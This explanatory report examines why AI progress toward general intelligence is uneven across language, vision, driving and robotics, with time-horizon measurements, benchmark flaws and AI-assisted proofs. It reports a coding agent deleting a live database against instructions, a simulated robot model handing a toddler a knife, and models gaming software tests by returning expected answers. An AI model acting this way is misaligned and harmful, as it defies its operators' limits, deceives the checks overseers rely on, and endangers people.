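# Uneven Progress and Expectations on the Way to Artificial General Intelligence: Language, Vision, Driving and Robotics

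## What does it mean to say that progress toward AGI is uneven?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Progress toward it has been uneven because machines have caught up with people in some kinds of work and remain far behind in others. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical theorems that had long been open. That November, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tested how well leading language models could steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial jobs. No model could move even one piece of laundry from a chair into a washing machine. Yet the highest scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did sums on an abacus with the same simulated hands and made no errors in ten attempts.

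Researchers disagree about the definition of AGI, including whether it covers physical chores such as laundry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counts only "cognitive tasks", which excludes chores. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner objects that AGI used to mean AI able to do everything a person can do, and that the narrower meaning gradually took hold over a few years.

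### Four domains

To compare progress, we can group tasks into domains, each with shared inputs, outputs and ways of failing. In language, the most familiar domain, the inputs and outputs are text, which may be an essay, a computer program or a proof. A wrong answer usually wastes only the time it takes someone to notice and correct it. Mistakes do more harm when a language model works as an agent, a system that takes actions on a computer by itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

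Vision systems take in images or video and produce a label, a count or a description. The seriousness of an error depends almost entirely on who acts on the answer. A misread medical scan can harm a patient, while a misread clock in a photo caption is unlikely to matter.

Driving turns a continuous stream of readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. The set of possible outputs is small, but the system must choose among them many times a second, and a bad choice can kill someone before anyone has time to correct it. Robotics also turns sensor readings into movement, but a robot has many more joints to control and far more kinds of object to handle. Its errors range from a dropped plate to an injury. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations,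 and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the situations to bring out failures, so the result shows the kind of mistake that is possible in robotics but doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home.

The four domains overlap. For example, a vision error in a self-driving car is also a driving failure, and a robot with good hands still cannot load a dishwasher if it cannot find the rack.

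### How developers train and test these systems

Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of existing data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then adapt it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human raters or from a program that checks the result, for instance by running code against its tests. Researchers call the second kind a verifiable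 reward. Pretraining therefore needs a large stock of recorded examples, and reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts. Both are much more available in some of the four domains than in others.

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into its next movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and output motor commands. The hard part is transfer, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best VLAs of 2025 could carry out a series of steps in an unfamiliar room if the setting was controlled, but they coped badly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events.

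To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The humanoid trial shows how much the rule matters. Artificial Analysis let each model practise a task five times, kept only the notes and code the model had written, and then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, so the score reflects some transfer. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 episodes but scored 71.0 out of 100, because partial success earned partial credit.

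Benchmarks also have flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites a review of nine widely used tests that found 2% to 42% of questions invalid, depending on the test. Test questions also sometimes leak into training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. Physical tasks are hard to score repeatably because rooms and machines vary and a job can have many acceptable solutions.

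### Capability, deployment and expectation

People use the word "progress" for capability, deployment and expectation. Capability is what a system can do, and how well, under stated conditions, which in practice mostly means in a test. Deployment is what organisations have put into use and people rely on. Expectation is what people believe a system can do now or will do by some date. People often treat a claim about one of these as if it settled the others.

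Capability, deployment and expectations differ widely for household robots. The AI Index reports a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of robotic manipulation, but 12% on household tasks. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap reflects harder jobs as well as messier surroundings. Deployment has barely begun. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, start-ups were only starting to test humanoids in homes in August 2026, and experts thought wider adoption would take years. Expectations ran decades ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues have collected old forecasts, including a Wall Street analyst's remark in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years off and a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Someone who saw only the simulated score might think household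 robots were nearly ready, while someone who looked only at homes might miss the progress in simulation.

Deployment depends on more than capability, because operators can choose the conditions. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, but the AI Index notes that the services it surveyed ran in areas with generally favourable weather and had people off-site ready to take over. Such a service is good evidence that the cars work well enough in those conditions, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform in snow.

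People can misjudge the AI tools they are already using, as well as future progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed AI was speeding them up, when it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, but the finding is a reason not to treat users' impressions as measurements.

Much of the gap between how well a system scores on tests and how far people rely on it is due to reliability, which differs from average ability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. A reliable system gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency) and keeps working when conditions change slightly (robustness). Its stated confidence matches its record (predictability), and its failures do limited damage (safety).

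One measure of consistency separates it from average ability. An agent attempts each task several times, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 50% of the time. The first always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The second has an even chance on every task, so *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equally, but an employer could give the first agent the half of the work it can do, while everything the second agent did would need checking.

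Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They deliberately left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Older industries base their standards on these rare catastrophic failures. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

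The same demand for reliability applies to the time horizon, a common measure of AI agents. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. In the figures that Bengio and colleagues give for software work, the best systems had a horizon of just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems have exceeded both figures, but the gap between them still shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% cut the feasible task to roughly a fifth of its length, and 80% is still far below what anyone would accept from a car.

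### Jaggedness between domains and within one model

Uneven abilities are usually called "jagged". Bengio and colleagues use the word because leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones", such as counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Toner traces the term to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it. In her account, some tasks that seem about equally hard to people are easy for the machine, while others are beyond it. Jaggedness is therefore a mismatch between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines, so a system can improve on every task and still be jagged.

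Writers use "uneven" to describe two different situations. In the first, progress differs between domains, and the comparison is between different machines. Kerry and Mishra (2025) point out in *The myth of the monolith* that most systems in autonomous driving and medical imaging are specialised models tuned to their field, which share little with a chatbot beyond basic methods. When such a system falls behind or pulls ahead, the cause may be its data, its budget or the rules its operators must follow. In the second, a single model's abilities are uneven. Toner gives a clear example from 2024, when several leading models correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines on a page crossed once or twice. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its abacus and its laundry, is an example from late 2026.

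Popular examples of uneven progress do not always make clear whether they describe one system or the whole field. The AI Index contrasts a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a score of 50.1% for reading analog clocks, a task on which people score 90.1%. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the medal, while the clock score belongs to the best of the models tested, so the contrast describes the field and not necessarily any one system. The distinction matters for AGI because engineers could in principle close every gap between domains with a collection of specialised machines, none of which was general.

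The boundary between language and robotics has started to blur now that general models control robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. The same models were uneven across two domains, and their good record in text was a poor guide to how they behaved with the robot.

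Unevenness inside a model also makes its average score misleading to users. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible tasks. The model is right at each known point and interpolates between them. Its expected squared error peaks halfway across each gap, and wider gaps produce larger errors. Gans compares this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons helps by shortening the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. If a model's known points are scattered at random, the gap a user meets is on average twice as wide as the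 average gap.

This is one reason deployment can lag behind capability even when everyone is rational. A person who will tolerate an average span of 6 metres is right to stay off the bridge, although its advertised average is 5. If the walker could see the pylons, the short spans would be usable at once, so a model that signals where it is unsure can be more useful than its average would indicate. Gans offers a stylised model without measurements, and the arithmetic assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. People who mostly ask common questions, for which training data is dense, would meet fewer long spans.

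It is much less clear why the gaps fall where they do. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that differences between tasks don't fully explain: larger models sometimes score worse than smaller ones, extra computing steps can lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems become more complex. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that the size of real systems makes the gaps hard to explain, since researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model computes them. Its experiment uses a small artificial task with known steps, in which a network has to predict the next state of a board and the prediction depends on certain sums. Training on the prediction gave the network a patchy version of the sums, which explained some but not all of its wrong predictions.

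## How large are the differences between domains?

Scores of 80% on a mathematics test and a robotics test can represent very different levels of ability, so percentages are of little use for comparing domains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses human working time as a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, for software and research work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied it to nine existing benchmarks in fields from contest mathematics to driving.

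### How METR put the benchmarks on one scale

The method starts with the time each task takes a human. METR had hired professionals to attempt the tasks in its own software suite, but about 24 of the 170 had no successful attempt, so their times are estimates. Times for the other benchmarks were rougher. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and got 24 right. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, he assigned times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, roughly how long such problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews.

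For some benchmarks, METR also increases the human task times to account for failed attempts. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks that the system does by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. People completed 72.36% of its tasks, so METR divided the recorded times by 0.7236, which turns a 60-second demonstration into 83 seconds. The adjusted figure is the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until someone succeeded.

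Next comes a curve that links task length to success. At the horizon *h*, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds by e^*β*, where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes is therefore:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

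Suppose *h* is 100 minutes and *β* is 0.6, so that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.82. A 200-minute task is one doubling past the horizon, so its odds are 1/1.82, or 0.55, which is a 35% chance of success. A 25-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so its odds are 1.82², or 3.3, which is a 77% chance.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction because a system that knows nothing can still get some answers right by guessing. METR adds a chance score *c*, which is 1/*n* for a question with *n* options, and the probability of a right answer becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. Without this correction, lucky guesses would make the system's horizon look longer than it is. The table shows how a system with a 100-minute horizon does on questions with and without multiple-choice options.

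| Human time | Success, open answer | Success, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 77% | 83% |
| 50 minutes | 65% | 73% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 63% |
| 200 minutes | 35% | 52% |
| 400 minutes | 23% | 42% |

To estimate *h* for benchmarks with results for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR found the values of *h* and *β* that made those results most likely. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both values. For these, METR set *β* to 0.6, roughly the average *β* on the software suite, and adjusted *h* until the predicted average matched the published score.

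A made-up benchmark with three tasks, which take a person 5, 20 and 80 minutes, shows how this works. A 20-minute horizon predicts success rates of 77%, 50% and 23% on these tasks. Those rates average 50%, so a system that scores 50% has an estimated horizon of 20 minutes. A score of 73% gives 80 minutes. At high scores the estimate becomes fragile. A score of 95% gives about 16 hours and 97% gives about 30 hours, although the longest task takes a person only 80 minutes.

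When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, where the true *β* is much higher than 0.6, the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

### What the comparison found in 2025

Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. For visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, or a few minutes at most, but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

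In the long run, differences in growth rate matter more than differences in starting point. If two systems both started with a horizon of one hour, after two years the one whose horizon doubles every 4 months would reach 64 hours, while the one whose horizon doubles every 20 months would reach about 2 hours 20 minutes.

Computer use and driving therefore lagged in different ways. At a 4-month doubling time, even the 50-fold gap in computer use equals only 5.6 doublings, or just under two years, and that delay stays the same if both horizons keep growing at that pace. Driving, however, was falling further behind each year.

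### What has happened since

Software horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. They were about 100 minutes in early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

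The intervals widened because the models were close to completing every task in the suite. METR (2026) had just enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated 8 hours or more. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

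METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Growth from 100 minutes to 40 hours in about 20 months is 24-fold, or one doubling every 4.4 months, so the pace of 2025 has held.

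AI agents have also improved quickly at using computers. The 2026 AI Index reports that the best OSWorld score rose from about 12% to 66.3%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies results verified by the OSWorld team, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%. People in the original study scored about 72%, so the benchmark no longer shows machines behind people.

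OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each task has many checkpoints. A partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, while a strict score counts only the tasks in which the agent passed them all. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial but 41.7% strict, in a run that used modified tasks and grading. The agent Simular Sai scored 73.0% partial and 28.25% strict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for that model on the tasks that work offline, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

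If every task took 96 minutes and *β* were 0.6, METR's formula would convert the strict scores to horizons of about 65 and 33 minutes. Software, at 40 hours, would then be some 40 to 70 times ahead, much as it was in 2025. This estimate is crude because the strict rule is harsh, one run changed the tasks, and the software figure comes from a different model. Still, it fits the earlier picture of two fields progressing at a similar pace, with software about two years ahead.

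The reasons for failure have changed more than the size of the gap. In a sample of 550 failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% on the new benchmark, where *OSWorld2.0* attributes failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrives mid-task, guessing when they should ask the user, and not checking their work. METR's software tasks, by contrast, are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come more from how messy the tasks are than from difficulty seeing a screen.

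### Where human time is a poor measure

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine, which is often not the case with video. In METR's data, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Taken literally, this result would give an old model a far longer horizon in video than any model then had in software. METR guards against such results by excluding a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28 (*β* below 0.25).

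One problem is that a video's length is not the time a person needs to answer a question about it, since viewers can skip ahead. Long videos may also consist mostly of irrelevant footage. METR tested this second possibility by running GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions with the relevant video segments marked. Each doubling of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3), so there may be no effect. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

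For the same reason, much of vision can't be usefully placed on this scale. A person can read a clock in seconds, even if a machine does it badly. Even in programming, not every measure of a task's size predicts whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relation to the price of the job.

Driving needed a different measure because the system keeps going until the driver has to take over, rather than finishing a task with a right answer. METR used Tesla owners' reports of these takeovers and converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers come at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to 50% at *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, so a car that needs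 help once an hour on average has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

This makes the driving figure much weaker evidence about driving than the software figures are about software. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and they may take over because they are nervous. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed to include it, so the 20-month doubling time describes only Tesla's system. Even a long horizon is not very reassuring, because a car with a 10-hour horizon would still need a person to take over about every 14 hours.

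Higher standards of reliability are much harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score at most 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the same is true of computer use, its rise from a couple of minutes to half an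 hour or more was the easy part, and progress may slow.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A 64-fold longer horizon is a difference in task length, and nobody knows how much more ability that represents.

The differences between domains are still too large to be explained by measurement error alone. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the software horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That could account for the difference between a 100-minute and a 200-minute horizon,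 but not for a 40-fold gap. The OSWorld estimate is less certain than the software ones because METR had only an overall score and had to assume *β*.

### Which work the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. METR points out that this also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, since a program that can grade a test can also supply a verifiable reward. Training therefore tends to work well in domains with good benchmarks. Epoch AI has found that progress recently accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

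Benchmark designers add to the bias by mostly choosing tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, as METR acknowledges of its own work. A task that will stay out of reach for a decade makes an uninformative benchmark, because every system scores zero. A survey of benchmarks will therefore tend to find rapid progress, and METR's finding that no domain had stalled partly reflects which domains have benchmarks.

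Evidence from real workplaces points to shorter horizons, even within software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A 50% horizon of a few hours is far short of a working week, and success rates differed widely between two kinds of work in the same company.

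*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasters have badly overestimated real-world ability. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal work for the same models, and 41 times longer than those at Google. These ratios compare real work with an extrapolation from a general capability index, so they don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Some jobs that employees give to an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But this gap within one domain is comparable to the gap between software and computer use, so whether a horizon comes from a test or a job matters a great deal.

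Other results show differences in the same direction. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

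METR notes that its benchmarks barely touch the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. They also provide little evidence about work in which people collaborate for months. Computer use was the only domain with a short horizon that the study covered well, so its results could not show whether the slowest domains usually catch up or stall.

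Physical work is probably among the slowest domains. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, when the best software horizon was nearly five hours. That ratio of about 145 to 1 is larger than any gap METR reported between its software and computer-use benchmarks, though one chore is weak evidence about housework in general.

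## Why did language, code and mathematics advance fastest?

Developers of language models had several advantages over developers of robots and self-driving cars. People had already written down much of what they know, and a model can learn from that text without anyone labelling it. Programs can check code and proofs, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and people can use the finished model through a web browser. Code and mathematics benefit from all of these advantages, and legal briefs and business plans benefit from most of them, but no program can check whether a brief or a plan is any good.

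### A stock of text that needs no labels

In 2024 Meta released Llama 3, a language model it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much. People wrote most text of this kind, including textbooks, forum answers and computer programs, for each other and not to train models. This text covers mathematics and programming especially well because a written proof or program contains nearly everything a reader needs to use it, whereas a recipe leaves out physical skills such as how to hold the knife.

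Pretraining turns text into prediction exercises by hiding the next token. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure penalises it by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the text reads "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the model gave "Celsius" a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2. The procedure then adjusts the model slightly to raise that probability. At 1/2, the penalty would be 1. Every token is the answer to one exercise, so 1,000 tokens of text provide about 1,000 exercises. Some of them require more than familiarity with phrasing. For example, the most reliable way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation.

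A result from May 2026 suggests how much wide reading can help. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can grow only very slightly faster than *n*, as it does on a suitably scaled square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Although this is small, the grid's equivalent of *δ* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than the grid, by a factor that keeps growing.

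The model had very little help. According to OpenAI (2026), it was a general-purpose model without special training for mathematics, and staff ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so the proof is one success from a larger batch. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. These nine mathematicians also wrote a simpler version of the proof and traced its crucial ideas to earlier number theory, parts of which had already been used in coding theory and sphere packing. The new step was to use an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems instead of a single one.

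Most of the ideas the proof needed had therefore already been published, but in a branch of mathematics that seemed remote from the problem. Most experts also probably believed the conjecture, which gave them little reason to look for a counterexample. A model trained on text from many branches of mathematics is well placed to connect ideas across them. But reasoning models are also trained to solve problems after pretraining, so we can't tell from the proof how much of the success came from the text.

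### Practice against an automatic checker

Models got further in mathematics than in law, and the better explanation is automatic checking, which allows training with verifiable rewards. The amount of text cannot explain the gap, because lawyers have also left centuries of it.

In one cycle of this training, the model might write eight solutions to a programming problem, and a program runs each of them against the problem's tests. Two solutions pass and get a reward of 1, while six fail and get 0. One common method compares each reward with the average of 0.25, which puts the passing solutions 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below it. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token choices in the passing solutions more likely and those in the failing solutions less likely. It repeats this with many other problems, and nobody has to write a sample solution or point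 out which line was wrong.

If all eight solutions fail, none of them is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in only about 8% of batches of eight. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally before it can learn from practice.

It also depends on how strict the checker is. Ordinary software tests try only some of the possible inputs, so a model can pass them with code that merely returns the expected answers. Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules.

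The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far people now rely on such checks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. There was no conventional paper, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

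Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the four checks involved. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one.

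Alpöge did much more than prompt Claude. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart in the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. An expert told the magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument made no sense and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Without the Lean check, mathematicians might have spent years deciding whether to believe the proof.

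The proof also suggests that a good checker can partly make up for a shortage of text. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written. But Claude could also draw on ordinary mathematics and other programming languages.

### Failed attempts are cheap

Frequent failure matters less when answers can be checked automatically. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. A proof checker will immediately identify a correct proof among 500 attempts, but someone with 500 draft legal briefs would have to read them to find a good one.

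Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have made any one of the improvements in a few months. But few experts would spend months on each of 67 problems for small improvements on a third of them.

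A failed attempt can still be useful. Before Alpöge's proof, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

OpenAI made far more expensive attempts on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The agents ran on an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy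 of the internet and send messages within their group.

Staff steered the work throughout. They gave groups different versions of each problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid at rest can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

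The agents also relied on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite cascade of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their version needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make the construction work with a smooth force. Credit for that step is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working with Alpöge on closely related problems, has suggested that OpenAI benefited from the pair's use of its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

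A researcher at OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including prize problems that they did not solve. These failed attempts cost money but caused no damage or injuries, whereas a company developing self-driving cars could not let them crash as often.

### Software rewrites and delivery to users

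Programmers have similar advantages when they move an existing program into a new language. The old program shows what the new one should do, and the compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, lists many of the mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun and employed him.

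Sumner planned the stages, supervised the agents and reorganised them when they worked too slowly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that he eventually had 16 Claude agents working on each of four separate copies of the code. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and each change went through two reviews before the agents saved it. None of the new code compiled at that point, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

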